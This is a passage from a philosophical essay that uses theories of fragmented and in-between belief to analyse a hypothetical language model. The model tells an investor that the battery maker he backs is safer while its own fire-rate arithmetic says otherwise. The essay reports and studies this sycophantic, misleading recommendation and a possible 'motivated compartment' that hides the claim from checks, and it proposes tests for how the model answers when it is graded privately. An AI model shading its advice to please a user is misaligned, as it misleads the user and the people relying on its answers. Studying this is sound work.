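These storage theories don't require a person to want the contradiction, whereas Donald Davidson's work on self-deception concerns a different sort of division. He argues that someone may have good evidence for a painful conclusion, and the pain of that thought leads them to form the opposite belief. The wish to avoid the truth then helps keep the two apart. The psychologist Robert Abelson similarly proposed that people check motivated or ideological beliefs for consistency differently, so that contradictions they find desirable can persist. Sommer and Lombrozo mention this idea as a rival to their own.

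People with the two sorts of division should react differently when someone points out the contradiction. Someone who has simply never considered the two beliefs together should usually correct one of them. Someone with a motive for keeping them apart should resist, change the subject or find a reason why the evidence doesn't count. Most of Sommer and Lombrozo's participants seem to have been in the first group. In their second study, when inconsistent participants changed their answers to questions like the whale ones, 97% of the changes were towards consistency.

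Egan describes another possible benefit of dividing beliefs that involves no self-deception. A believer who sometimes forms beliefs in an unreliable way can limit the damage by keeping the doubtful ones out of most of their reasoning. If the investor's remark has given the Alder model a false belief, the homeowners are better off if that belief doesn't affect the insurance premiums.

The Alder model would have a motivated compartment only if something like a wish to keep the investor happy kept the fire rates out of its recommendations. Training could produce the same pattern without such a wish. If the people who rate the model's answers reward both warm recommendations and correct arithmetic, it may learn both habits without having to reconcile them. Its reaction to the contradiction would therefore be informative, although a model that has learned to agree with users may concede either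 point without resolving the contradiction.

### What could play the part of a fragment in a language model

A chatbot doesn't move between rooms, so something else must determine which information it can use, as the two rooms did for the dog. The most obvious candidate is the text in the context window. The investor's remark could make some of the information in the weights easier to use and some of it harder, as a familiar room does for a person. Alternatively, training may leave several separate copies of a fact in the weights, each of which the model can reach only from a certain kind of text. Or the model may have different internal machinery for different tasks, such as recommending and checking.

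Models have uneven access to what they have learned. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) collects several examples from other researchers. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models can correctly recite many facts in text that resembles a Wikipedia article but fail to produce them when asked a question. Goldman and colleagues found that frontier models answering without extended reasoning often couldn't recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia contained it only in another. The reversal curse closely resembles Jack's trouble with his neighbour, because in both cases the information can be recalled in only one direction. But these are all failures to retrieve information, and none of them shows a model using contradictory answers in different settings.

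#### Training on the same text in several alphabets

Howe and Wingate wanted to know whether a model would notice that it was learning the same thing twice. They made an extreme case of it. A language model reads text as a series of numbers, each standing for a word or a piece of a word, and their vocabulary had V = 16,384 such pieces. To make further copies of the language, they gave piece t in copy j the number

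jV + t

so that piece 500 became 16,884 in copy 1 and 33,268 in copy 2. The effect is like printing English in several secret alphabets that have no letters in common. What the model can learn about English is the same in all of them, so an ideal learner could pool everything.

They trained models with between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on roughly 131 billion pieces of text. The models mostly failed to pool what they learned across alphabets. With eight alphabets, a model of 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many training steps as its single-alphabet counterpart to predict new text equally accurately. Models trained on more alphabets still made worse predictions at the end of training.

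When Howe and Wingate gave corresponding pieces in every alphabet the same starting values, the model learned as efficiently as one with a single alphabet. A shared solution was therefore possible, but the model didn't learn it in ordinary training, which begins from random starting values.

When the training data included translations, with the same passage first in one alphabet and then in another, the models soon learned to translate almost perfectly. For most numbers of alphabets, this did not help them pool what they had learned in each one. At the billion-parameter scale with eight alphabets, translations helped only when they made up half of the training data. A model can therefore learn to convert one body of information into another on request and still go on learning the two separately.

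In a more natural test, Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and wrote facts about them as both short biographies and questions with answers. A small model trained only on the biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in them. Another model of the same size, trained on both formats with the ordinary shared vocabulary, answered nearly all the questions correctly but completed only 18.8% of the same facts in the biographies. Giving each format its own vocabulary raised that figure to 51.5%.

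These experiments support something like isolation and redundancy in small models. They are much weaker evidence of inconsistency, because every alphabet and format carried the same facts. Howe and Wingate acknowledge that the problem may disappear in larger models, and they ran most of their experiments only once per setting. The investor's questions also differ far less than two alphabets do, since he writes in the same language whether he wants a recommendation or a premium. The results are more relevant to the model that a developer trained on thousands of Alder brochures. That model might learn to write in brochures that Alder is safer, and never connect this claim with what it has learned from fire statistics.

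#### Using a fact and confirming a sentence

According to The Decoder's short article *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic has reported that its much larger Claude models use one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article relays comments that the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson made in MIT Technology Review. It gives no figures and doesn't describe the method, so the finding deserves less weight for now than Howe and Wingate's detailed results.

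If the finding is right, it suggests where to look for a boundary between fragments. It fits Slocum and colleagues' gravity model, which used the false law but rejected it in someone else's text. It fits the Alder model less well. A separate mechanism for confirming sentences would put the boundary between the criticism task and the other two, because pricing insurance and choosing a battery both use the facts about fires, while only the criticism task involves judging whether a sentence is true. But the model's insurance premium was consistent with its criticism, and its battery choice for the nursery was not.

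Batson draws a different lesson from such results. He compares a model to a book that praises pizza on page five and pasta on page 17, and thinks it is a mistake to ask which food the book really prefers. A defender of fragmented beliefs would reply that an atlas is also divided into pages, but someone has to use it to navigate. Whether a model's information guides an agent in this way, and whether it is the same agent in each context, is a separate question from how that information is divided.

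### Whether fragments explain anything

The main objection to this view is Egan's own warning that a theorist can fit any behaviour by adding belief states. If the model chooses Alder for a nursery and Birch for a hospital, the theorist can add one belief state for nurseries and another for hospitals. Elga and Rayo raise the same worry about adding rows to access tables.

The fewer rows a table has, the fewer patterns of answers it can fit. Suppose a tester sets ten tasks, each of which the model can answer as if Alder were safer or as if Birch were. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers, and a table with ten rows fits all of them. Now suppose that, before seeing any answers, the tester sorts the ten tasks into two rows, one for comparing and recommending and one for calculating and checking. Each row must give the same verdict throughout, so the table fits only 2², or 4,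 of the 1,024 patterns. If the model's answers form one of those four, we learn something from the fit, though we may learn nothing if the tester draws up the rows after seeing the answers.

Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Bendaña and Mandelbaum have a stricter standard. They take fragments to be actual stores of information in the mind, so the right number of fragments is the number of stores that exist. Egan regards the choice between such constraints as an open and urgent question. For a language model, the stricter standard has the advantage that researchers can sometimes find out how many stores there are by examining the model's internals.

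In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that any of this rescues the idea. A defender of fragments will want to say roughly that if you believe a claim and the fragment containing it is active, you will behave as if the claim is true. But according to Norby, a fragment being active just means that its beliefs are guiding your behaviour. This law then amounts to saying that when you are disposed to behave as if a claim is true, you are disposed to behave as if it is true.

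We can avoid the circularity by describing the conditions independently, for instance as "the user wants a recommendation". Norby replies that the conditions then provide the whole explanation, so we can drop the fragments. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* argues similarly that if beliefs are patterns of disposition, fragmentation restates what we wanted to explain, and if they are stored representations, the explanation comes from how the mind accesses them.

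Norby and the chapter on implicit bias are right about a theory that only matches single beliefs with single cues. But a fragment is supposed to hold a body of information. If the investor's remark opens a fragment, other claims in it should become available at the same time, perhaps that Alder has the better casing or the more careful factory. Norby has some evidence against this for people. A picture of an octopus may help someone recall facts about octopuses without activating their ideas about spiders, even though one memory system stores both. This suggests that cues tend to retrieve particular memories rather than whole compartments. We can't know without testing the model whether its claims about Alder switch together or one at a time, but the usefulness of fragments depends heavily on the answer.

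### Failures of reasoning within a fragment

In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Schwarz finds the theory too crude for a different reason. A poor chess player overlooks a move that lets the opponent win two moves later. The player knows the rules and can see the pieces, and if someone explained the danger step by step, they would already know each step. They can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. The fragment theories that Schwarz knows of don't explain why the number should matter.

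The difficulty is most serious for versions like Lewis's and Stalnaker's, which treat each fragment as perfectly logical. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, show that if one fragment contains all the premises of a proof and the rules needed for it, the believer already knows the conclusion in that fragment, however long the proof. To avoid this, the theorist has to say that whenever someone misses a consequence, the premises are spread across different fragments. For the chess player, that would mean that the rules and the position were never in the same fragment, which is hard to believe of someone who is making legal moves.

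Elga and Rayo have a partial answer. In their later theory, a thinker gains access to another batch of obvious consequences each time their attention shifts, so reaching a distant conclusion takes a train of thought. The chess player may stop too soon. Bjerring and Tang argue that their objection is still a problem for this theory.

The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the Alder results, because the reversed question and the expected number of fires are each one step from the claim, and only one of them shifted. But many interesting consequences of a biased claim take more steps to reach. Suppose a tester asks the model to plan a city's fire budget, and the plan depends on the Alder claim together with seven other facts. If the plan doesn't change, it would be a mistake to infer a boundary between fragments, because the model may have had full access to the claim and failed to work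 through all the steps.

### Whether a fragment contains a belief

Norby also raises a problem for the view that the Alder model believes the claim in one fragment. Suppose a friend says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." You know the tooth isn't gold, but you carry on as if it were, to keep the conversation moving. Stalnaker calls this acceptance. You behave as if the tooth is gold in some circumstances, and that is all the theory of fragments requires of a belief. So the theory by itself can't distinguish a fragment of belief from something a person merely goes along with for a while.

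This matters for the investor's model because acceptance is very close to the supposition described in the previous section. The top row of the access table would look the same if the model had only been going along with the idea that Alder is safer. To tell whether this is what happened, we need evidence from outside the table, such as whether the model drops the claim when the user asks it to set assumptions aside.

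Defenders of fragments disagree about how much it takes to believe something. As Bjerring and Tang present Stalnaker's view, a person believes a claim if it holds in at least one of their fragments. By that standard the Alder model believes that Birch is safer, and it also believes that Alder is safer, provided that the fragment behind the Alder claim is one of belief and not acceptance. Elga and Rayo find this rule tempting but reject it. They would attribute a belief only when the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. The Alder model shows that behaviour when it compares and recommends, but not when it calculates or checks. On their standard there may be no straightforward answer to whether it believes that Alder is safer, which brings their view close to Schwitzgebel's idea of in-between belief.

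## The view that the model is in between believing and not believing

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that for some believers, once we have described what they tend to do, conclude and feel, there is nothing more to find out about what they "really" believe.

### Belief as a pattern, like a personality trait

A hot-tempered person tends to get angry at small provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight. Being hot-tempered is just having enough tendencies like these. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing there is beer in the fridge is likewise just having enough of the dispositions we associate with that belief.

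Some of these dispositions are behavioural, such as saying that there is beer and going to the fridge to get one. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Even a feeling of agreement can mislead, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central those are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that the person believes the claim.

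The dispositions in the stereotype for a belief hold only when other things are equal. Joe believes he has beer, but he is stingy and may not admit it to a thirsty guest. We excuse this departure from the stereotype because it is confined to such guests, and it doesn't count at all against saying that he has the belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule can separate excused departures from the rest. In practice we consider how wide a range of circumstances a departure covers and how much they matter.

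### Judging something without fully believing it

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she looks at a new class, the black students never look bright to her. An excellent essay surprises her more if a black student wrote it, and her bias affects her grading. She may know about this bias and try to correct it.

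Whenever Juliet thinks about whether the races are equal, she judges that they are. This judgment is a momentary event, whereas a belief is a lasting state that she would have even while asleep. Usually a person who makes a judgment also comes to have the matching belief. If someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as head of his department, he is at once disposed to take his forms and questions to John and to look for John in the head's office. Juliet's judgment has not changed her other dispositions in this way, so she is in between believing and not believing that the races are equal.

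Other philosophers attribute definite beliefs to Juliet. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she believes in equality, and that her biased reactions come from something other than belief, such as habit or association. They hold that beliefs, unlike habits, respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often respond to evidence too. For example, a driver who starts using a new car park soon walks the right way after work without thinking about it. He adds that people's considered political judgments can be very slow to respond to evidence. David Hunter would say that Juliet believes the racist claim. That fits her daily behaviour but leaves out her reasoning. Brie Gertler seems to favour saying that she believes both claims. Schwitzgebel finds it clearer to list the ways in which Juliet does and doesn't act like an egalitarian, and thinks that adding "she believes both"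 only causes confusion.

### The Alder model, disposition by disposition

Juliet's explicit statement is well supported, but her reactions are biased. The Alder case is the reverse, because the model's explicit statement to the investor is biased but its calculations are sound. The table compares the model with someone who fully believes that Alder is safer.

| Disposition expected of a believer | Kind | The model |
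|---|---|---|
| Says that Alder is safer when the investor asks | Behavioural | Has it |
| Denies that Birch's battery catches fire less often | Behavioural | Has it |
| Chooses Alder for a nursery school | Behavioural | Has it |
| Concludes that 10,000 homes would have fewer Alder fires | Cognitive | Lacks it |
| Concludes that Alder should have the lower premium | Cognitive | Lacks it |
| Accepts the claim in someone else's text | Behavioural | Lacks it |
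| Makes the claim to users with no stake in Alder | Behavioural | Lacks it |
| Feels surprise on learning that Alder has more fires | Phenomenal | Unknown |

The model also partly fits the stereotype for believing that Birch is safer, since it has most of the dispositions that an Alder believer would lack. Schwitzgebel allows someone to be in between on both a claim and its denial, but not to fully believe both, because the dispositions that go with one conflict with those that go with the other.

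Before calling the model in between, though, we have to ask whether it has an excuse for saying "Alder". If it says this only to please the investor, it resembles Joe with his thirsty guest, and it simply believes that Birch is safer. Schwitzgebel's account is therefore compatible with the shallow-output view. We can't use the account to decide which view is right until we know how the model behaves when it has no one to please.

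The answer also depends on how many conversations we consider. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, so calling her honest is nearly right. If few users own a stake in Alder, saying that the investor's model believes Birch is safer may also be nearly right. The model trained on thousands of brochures would be a better example of in-between belief if it recommended Alder to everyone yet still got the fire arithmetic right, because it would depart much more widely from both stereotypes.

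### Why the account leaves no further question

Schwitzgebel's computer is stable except when he has recently printed something. The right answer to "Is it stable?" is yes if his son wants to play games on a plane, and no if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Someone who knows exactly when it crashes has nothing more to learn about whether it is stable.

The same goes for the Alder model. A friend warning the investor could fairly say, "It thinks Alder is safer, so don't rely on it," and an insurer who uses the model only for premiums could say that it knows Birch is safer. Each description suits its purpose, but a careful general description would include the whole table.

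Saying that the model is in between believing and not believing is different from saying that we can't find out what it believes. Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana. But she becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel argues that we could know everything about Geraldine and still be unable to classify her as believing or not believing that her son smokes.

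His argument depends on a view he calls superficialism. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he says that facts about belief are facts about actual and potential behaviour and experience, together with the cognitive steps that connect them. How the mind produces these doesn't matter. Suppose Trina and Jordan both find plaid dungarees hideous, feel the same way about them and refuse to wear them, but their minds work very differently inside. If we used "belief" only for Trina's state, we would need another word for what the two friends have in common. What they have in common is more useful to know when choosing their birthday presents, and Schwitzgebel thinks it is what we should mean by "belief".

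On this view, a high truth-probe score for "Alder is safer" could help explain or predict the model's answers, but it couldn't show that the model had a belief if the matching dispositions were missing. Someone who thinks a belief is a stored representation would reject this and would still want to know what the model had stored.

In *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, Tumulty also argues that some statements about belief can be neither determinately true nor determinately false. She rejects the assumption that whenever we fail at one cognitive activity, we must be succeeding at another. If she is right, a model that falls short of believing a claim need not be successfully supposing it or pretending it is true.

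### What happens if the model has no experiences

Schwitzgebel holds that anything without conscious experience would lack the phenomenal dispositions involved in belief, so it could at best be a borderline or in-between believer, however well it behaved. Most scientists don't think current AI systems are meaningfully conscious, and he expects lasting disagreement once some influential researchers begin to think they are.

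If models have no experiences, then on his full account a model is at best in between even about Paris being the capital of France. "In between" would then be true of the Alder claim without distinguishing it from anything else the model says. To separate the two issues, Schwitzgebel introduces belief*, pronounced "belief-star", which leaves experience out. Roughly, a language model believes* a claim if it

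- consistently states the claim when asked about it;
- often states it where it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- commonly draws plain conclusions from it when they matter to an answer;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it gets new evidence against the claim.

By these conditions the Alder model doesn't clearly believe* that Alder is safer, because it contradicts the claim whenever it calculates. It doesn't clearly believe* that Birch is safer either, because it drops that answer when a user mentions an investment, which is not evidence about fires. So the model may also be in between believing* and not believing*, for reasons that have nothing to do with consciousness.

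In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the models of the time didn't generally meet his conditions, except perhaps for widely shared knowledge such as the capital of France. Models have improved greatly since then, but a model can still meet the conditions for one claim and fail them for another. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect people to keep the asterisk. If someone moves the pills a nursing robot left in a drawer yesterday, and the robot goes to that drawer to get them, people will say that it believes the pills are there.

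#### Grading belief on several scales

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) also sets consciousness aside and suggests treating models as "minimal cognitive agents", which may have beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. Shevlin would replace the yes-or-no question about belief with several scales, such as how much a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other information in reasoning and how much feeling it carries.

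One scale may not be enough, because a conviction can be firm and still barely spread. People with Capgras delusion, for example, are often strongly convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't work the consequences, such as who made the switch and why, into their picture of the world. Shevlin cites Egan's suggestion that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination.

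The Alder claim would have a different profile. The model uses it in only some of its reasoning, it didn't come from evidence, and it lasts only as long as the conversation. Shevlin points out that many of the beliefs models pick up from users are short-lived, and that people's beliefs about where they left their glasses don't last long either. The proposal would let us compare the two cases without first deciding whether either is a belief. However, Shevlin only sketches it, and doesn't say how to measure each scale or how much each should count.

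### Whether degrees of belief would do instead

Schwitzgebel accepts that low confidence is one way to be in between, but he doesn't think it covers every case. Geraldine is confident of one thing about her son at lunch with a friend and of the opposite late at night, which is different from being 60% sure.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, thinks ordinary degrees of belief can handle such changes. A coherent person can have a degree of belief of 0 in a claim given one body of background information and 1 given another. Even a change without evidence might just show that the person's degree of belief is unstable. Being in between could then mean having a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context.

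This explains the difference between the investor and other users well, but it is harder to apply within the investor's conversation, because his remark is in the context in all five tests. Let r be the model's degree of belief that the recorded fire rates are swapped. By the same calculation as for the access table, the model should expect 6 − 3r Alder fires and 3 + 3r Birch fires in 10,000 homes. It should judge Alder safer only if r is above 0.5, but a $60 premium for Alder is based on 6 fires, which fits only r = 0. If each answer honestly reflects the model's degree of belief, no single value of r explains both answers.

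Rowbottom could reply that each new question changes the context, so r can change too. We would then need a separate degree of belief for each kind of question, which is what an access table in Elga and Rayo's later theory provides. This would keep degrees of belief but make the proposal a form of fragmentation.

Schwitzgebel replies that a shifting degree of belief leaves out a person's overall attitude. When Juliet is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, we still want to say what she believes about it. She can also have both reactions at once, as when she marks down a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. A model could similarly recommend Alder for a school and budget for Alder's higher number of fires in the same answer.

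Rowbottom also doubts that mixed dispositions show an in-between state. A skater who moves warily across thin ice but warns nobody else may be quite sure that the ice is thin and be hoping to see someone fall through. Schwitzgebel can treat this as an excused departure, as Rowbottom partly concedes. Rowbottom's other objection is that it makes little sense to speak of the proportion of dispositions a person has when the list may have no end. In the Alder case, a tester could make the model look less like a believer by adding twenty more questions about premiums. Schwitzgebel relies on how central each disposition is, but he leaves that to the judgment of whoever is describing the believer. So two careful testers could agree on every answer the model gives and still disagree about how close it is to believing the claim.

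### Whether stored representations explain more

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that a list of dispositions describes the pattern without explaining it. They explain the pattern with separate belief stores of the kind Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe. On their account, Juliet has an egalitarian belief in one store, which guides her speech and conscious planning, and a racist belief in another, which guides her less deliberate behaviour. They say that Geraldine believes both that her son smokes marijuana and that he doesn't, even while she is busy at work and not thinking about him.

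They support this with experiments in which the form of a belief, or a conflict between beliefs, seems to affect behaviour. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. The two piles are the same, so the difference seems to come from how people represent the task. In another experiment, participants turned knobs and then agreed to tell other people that this dull task had been fun. Those paid $1 to lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that people who lie for a trivial sum have beliefs that conflict with their belief that they are good, and ease the discomfort by coming to believe the task was fun. Schwitzgebel could add this reaction to a stereotype, but his account wouldn't have predicted it.

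Schwitzgebel objects to defining belief by a mechanism that scientists have yet to find, though not to studying how minds produce behaviour. In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he promised to abandon his view if researchers identified the structure that amounts to believing that your daughter is at school. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he argues that representationalists also struggle to say which of many nearly redundant representations a person has stored. For example, someone who believes there are eight planets seems also to believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that experiments can help to settle which claims are stored, because people should usually judge a stored claim faster than one they have to infer.

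Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory is difficult to apply to a language model. In their account, contrary evidence puts a believer into an unpleasant state, and a belief grows stronger over time if left alone. Shevlin thinks models are unlikely to have such features, which come from human psychology. If belief requires them, the Alder model may have no beliefs, not even that Paris is the capital of France. That wouldn't explain why some of its answers on batteries shift and others don't. Schwitzgebel has the stronger position here, since a general account of belief shouldn't depend on details of human minds. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that the table of dispositions doesn't explain why the nursery answer shifts and the premium doesn't.

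Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, add that Schwitzgebel's cases have different causes. Someone who can remember an old friend's name only with a prompt still has the information but has trouble retrieving it. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power and doubts it in debates, has two conflicting beliefs. Juliet has a conscious belief in tension with an unconscious state. The first two diagnoses would also fit the Alder model. It might fail to retrieve the fire rates when it compares batteries, or it might have learned two conflicting claims. A developer would need to know which, because making the fire rates easier to retrieve might fix the first problem but not the second.

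Moore and Botterill also argue that most beliefs have no stereotype, because what people do because of a belief depends on their desires and their other beliefs. Socrates believed there was hemlock in the cup and drank it anyway. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. Schwitzgebel replies to the older form of this objection that he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states, so a disposition in the stereotype can depend on a desire. An example is the disposition to go to the fridge if one wants a beer. Moore and Botterill answer that for most beliefs the list of such conditions would be hopelessly long and varied.

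Their objection matters little in the Alder case, because nearly everyone wants fewer fires and the claim has obvious uses. It would matter more if the model made a biased claim about something like the year Alder was founded. Hardly anything people do depends on that date, so a tester would have few dispositions to check beyond the model's own statements. Even the nursery answer is evidence about what the model believes only if something in the model works like a wish to keep children safe.

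### How in-between belief relates to fragments

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, Geraldine at her desk believes two contradictory things, while on Schwitzgebel's she doesn't fully believe either. Yet both sides could agree on everything she will do, so part of their dispute is about the word "belief". Bendaña and Mandelbaum invite readers who want to reserve that word for more respectable states to read "information" instead, but point out that we would still have to ask how the mind stores that information.

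The views can be combined if "in between" describes the pattern of dispositions and fragments explain it. Schwitzgebel allows for this. He notes that on the major representational theories, a representation in one part of the mind must also be integrated with the rest to count as a belief. He thinks a person with two conflicting representations, each only partly integrated, is plausibly in between. The Alder model could be like this, with one body of information guiding its recommendations and another guiding its calculations.

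But in-between belief doesn't require fragments. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the telephone number of an old apartment. At first he could recite it, later he needed a prompt, and eventually he might only be able to pick it out of a list. A single fading memory would explain this. A model that had only partly learned a fact might behave similarly.

A believer can also have fragments without being in between believing and not believing. If the Alder model had a fragment that became active only in response to one oddly worded question, the model would still fit the stereotype for believing that Birch is safer in almost all other situations. Schwitzgebel could say that it plainly believed this, while a fragment theorist would want to include the odd case in the access table.

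## Patterns of spread that would tell the views apart

The five questions about Alder are not enough to decide between these views, partly because the tester asked each one in only one setting. The tester always asked for the premium as a calculation and the nursery as a recommendation. If the premium stays at $60, the model may be calculating from the true fire rates, or the claim may never affect premiums. To find out which, a tester has to ask about each consequence in more than one setting.

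Two settings are enough to show the method. In an advice chat, the investor asks questions in ordinary conversation. On a worksheet, the investor uploads a risk form and the model fills in the blanks. Both settings cover the same four consequences: the reversed question, the expected number of fires, the premium and the battery for the nursery. This adds a question about fire numbers to the advice chat and a blank for the nursery's battery to the worksheet. As before, the tester keeps the remark about the investment in the context window and asks each question in a separate copy of the conversation. The tester then repeats everything with one added sentence: "Leave aside anything we have been assuming."

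Settings can also differ in how the model has to answer. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition. She couldn't describe the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, but when someone asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly at once. A model's words and actions may likewise depend on different information, so a third setting might have the model order the batteries with a purchasing tool.

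### What each view leads us to expect

The table gives the expected results for the Alder model, assuming that any fragmentation separates advice from worksheets. "Shifts" means the answer moves towards the one that would be right if Alder were safer.

| View | Advice chat | Worksheet | After the request to set assumptions aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow output | The reversed question shifts, fires and premiums don't, and the nursery depends on the wording | The same, if the wording is the same | No firm prediction |
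| Supposition | All four shift | All four shift | All four return to Birch |
| Fragments | All four shift | None shift | Little change, unless the request activates the other fragment |
| Motivated compartment | Answers that favour Alder shift, except where they would expose the claim to the fire record | The same | Resistance, or a new excuse for Alder |
| In-between belief | Some shift | Some shift, not always the same ones | Some return to Birch |
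| Middling degree of belief | Both premiums move towards $45, and the other answers are hesitant | The same | Little change |

If the claim is a shallow output, the model's answer to the reversed question should shift, because that question makes the same point in other words, while its estimate of the number of fires should stay the same. A tester can check this by separating wording from logic. "Which make will the fire brigade visit more often?" is close to the claim in logic but shares few words with it. "Write a slogan for a nursery that has chosen a safe battery" shares more words, but the claim implies hardly anything about what the slogan should say. If the slogan shifts and the answer to the fire brigade question doesn't, the spread is following the wording.

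Slocum and colleagues wrote some of their questions so that a model couldn't answer in line with a false claim just by repeating it. For the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries without mentioning cakes' baking temperature.

If the model is trying to please the investor, the boundary should instead fall between answers the investor will see and answers that only a private grader will see. Similarly, Rowbottom's skater moves warily and holds back only the warning, which the other skaters would hear.

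If the supposition view is right, the first two columns will contain many shifts and the last will contain none. Slocum and colleagues made a similar request in stronger terms, telling models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe". Models that had been given a false claim only in a prompt moved substantially back towards the truth, as we should expect if they were supposing it. But telling a model that it has learned something false also gives it evidence against the claim, so a model that believed the claim might reasonably reconsider. A fairer request would tell the model that it no longer needs to assume the premise, without hinting that the premise is wrong.

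The fragment view makes the strongest prediction in the table. If the advice chat activates a fragment in which Alder is safer, the model should tell the investor in that chat to expect fewer Alder fires in 10,000 homes, and should price Alder's insurance lower. On the worksheet, it should choose Birch for the nursery. If the nursery answer shifts in the advice chat but the fire count there stays at 6, this way of dividing the fragments is wrong. A tester could check Bendaña and Mandelbaum's prediction about irrelevant surroundings by keeping the questions word for word the same and changing only the format they appear in.

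A motivated compartment should keep the biased claim out of some calculations but not others. The fire count is a risky answer for someone protecting the claim, because it invites comparison with the record. Calculations that don't involve fire statistics carry no such risk. Suppose 1,000 customers will each buy whichever battery is safer, at $8,000 apiece, and the investor asks how much Alder will take in. The answer is $8 million if Alder is safer and nothing if it isn't. If fragments divide calculation from advice, both the fire count and the sales figure should still imply that Birch is safer. If a motive maintains the division, the fire count should stay the same but the sales figure should change to $8 million.

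In-between belief is compatible with a much messier grid. Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it the next morning and again the day after. Ben might turn off if the car in front of him did, and otherwise carry on to the bridge. A model whose answers depended on many small influences like that car would have a mixed profile that no short list of settings could predict. But in-between belief can also be orderly. Schwitzgebel's Tim is stubborn on weekdays and compliant at weekends, and there is still no plain yes-or-no answer to whether he is stubborn. So a disorderly grid counts against fragments, but an orderly one is compatible with both views.

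The last row of the table comes from the earlier formula for expected fires. A model that gives a 0.5 chance that the recorded rates are swapped should expect 4.5 fires in 10,000 homes for each make and charge $45 for both. The premium is a better test here than a forced choice, because someone who is 60% sure that Alder is safer may pick Alder every time, and their doubt wouldn't show. Hesitation is also informative, so a tester should keep unclear answers. Elga and Rayo point out that calling their witness "highly uncertain" would lead us to expect wavering or a refusal to commit, whereas the witness is confident in both tasks. Slocum and colleagues skipped answers that their grader found ambiguous. That is reasonable when testing which of two claims a model favours, but here it would remove the main sign of a middling belief.

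### How averages hide the pattern

Suppose two models answer many questions in both settings, and the tester records how often each answers as if Alder were safer.

| | Advice chat | Worksheet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two models have the same average but behave very differently. An investor who asks Model A for advice will nearly always hear that Alder is safer, but an insurer who uses its worksheets will seldom be misled. Model B is equally unreliable for both. Model A's row fits fragmented belief, and Model B's might fit an in-between degree of belief.

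Even within one setting, the rate leaves something out. Take two questions from the same setting and suppose that, once the setting is fixed, chance affects each answer separately. Model A's two answers agree with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

and the figure is the same on the worksheet. Model B's agree half the time. If Model B's answers turned out to agree much more often than that, something else would be switching them together, perhaps a detail of the prompt that the tester hadn't thought to record. The rates of 50% would then be averages over a hidden setting.

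### Putting a number on spread

A raw rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how the model would have answered anyway and how far it could have moved. As an illustration, and not as an established metric, we could define

spread = (rate with the cue − neutral rate) / (rate when the claim is well supported − neutral rate).

Each rate is the share of answers that fit the claim. For the nursery, suppose the model recommends Alder in 10% of neutral conversations, perhaps because its battery is smaller. When the user supplies a safety regulator's finding that Alder's battery catches fire less often, and mentions no investment, the model recommends Alder in 82%. It doesn't reach 100% because size and price still matter. With the remark about the investment and no such finding, the rate is 46%. Then

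spread = (0.46 − 0.10) / (0.82 − 0.10) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5.

The remark moves the nursery recommendation half as far as good evidence would, which is a spread of 0.5. A spread of 0 means the recommendation doesn't move, and 1 means the remark moves it as far as the regulator's finding does. The spread is above 1 if the remark moves the recommendation further than the finding does, and negative if the recommendation moves in the opposite direction.

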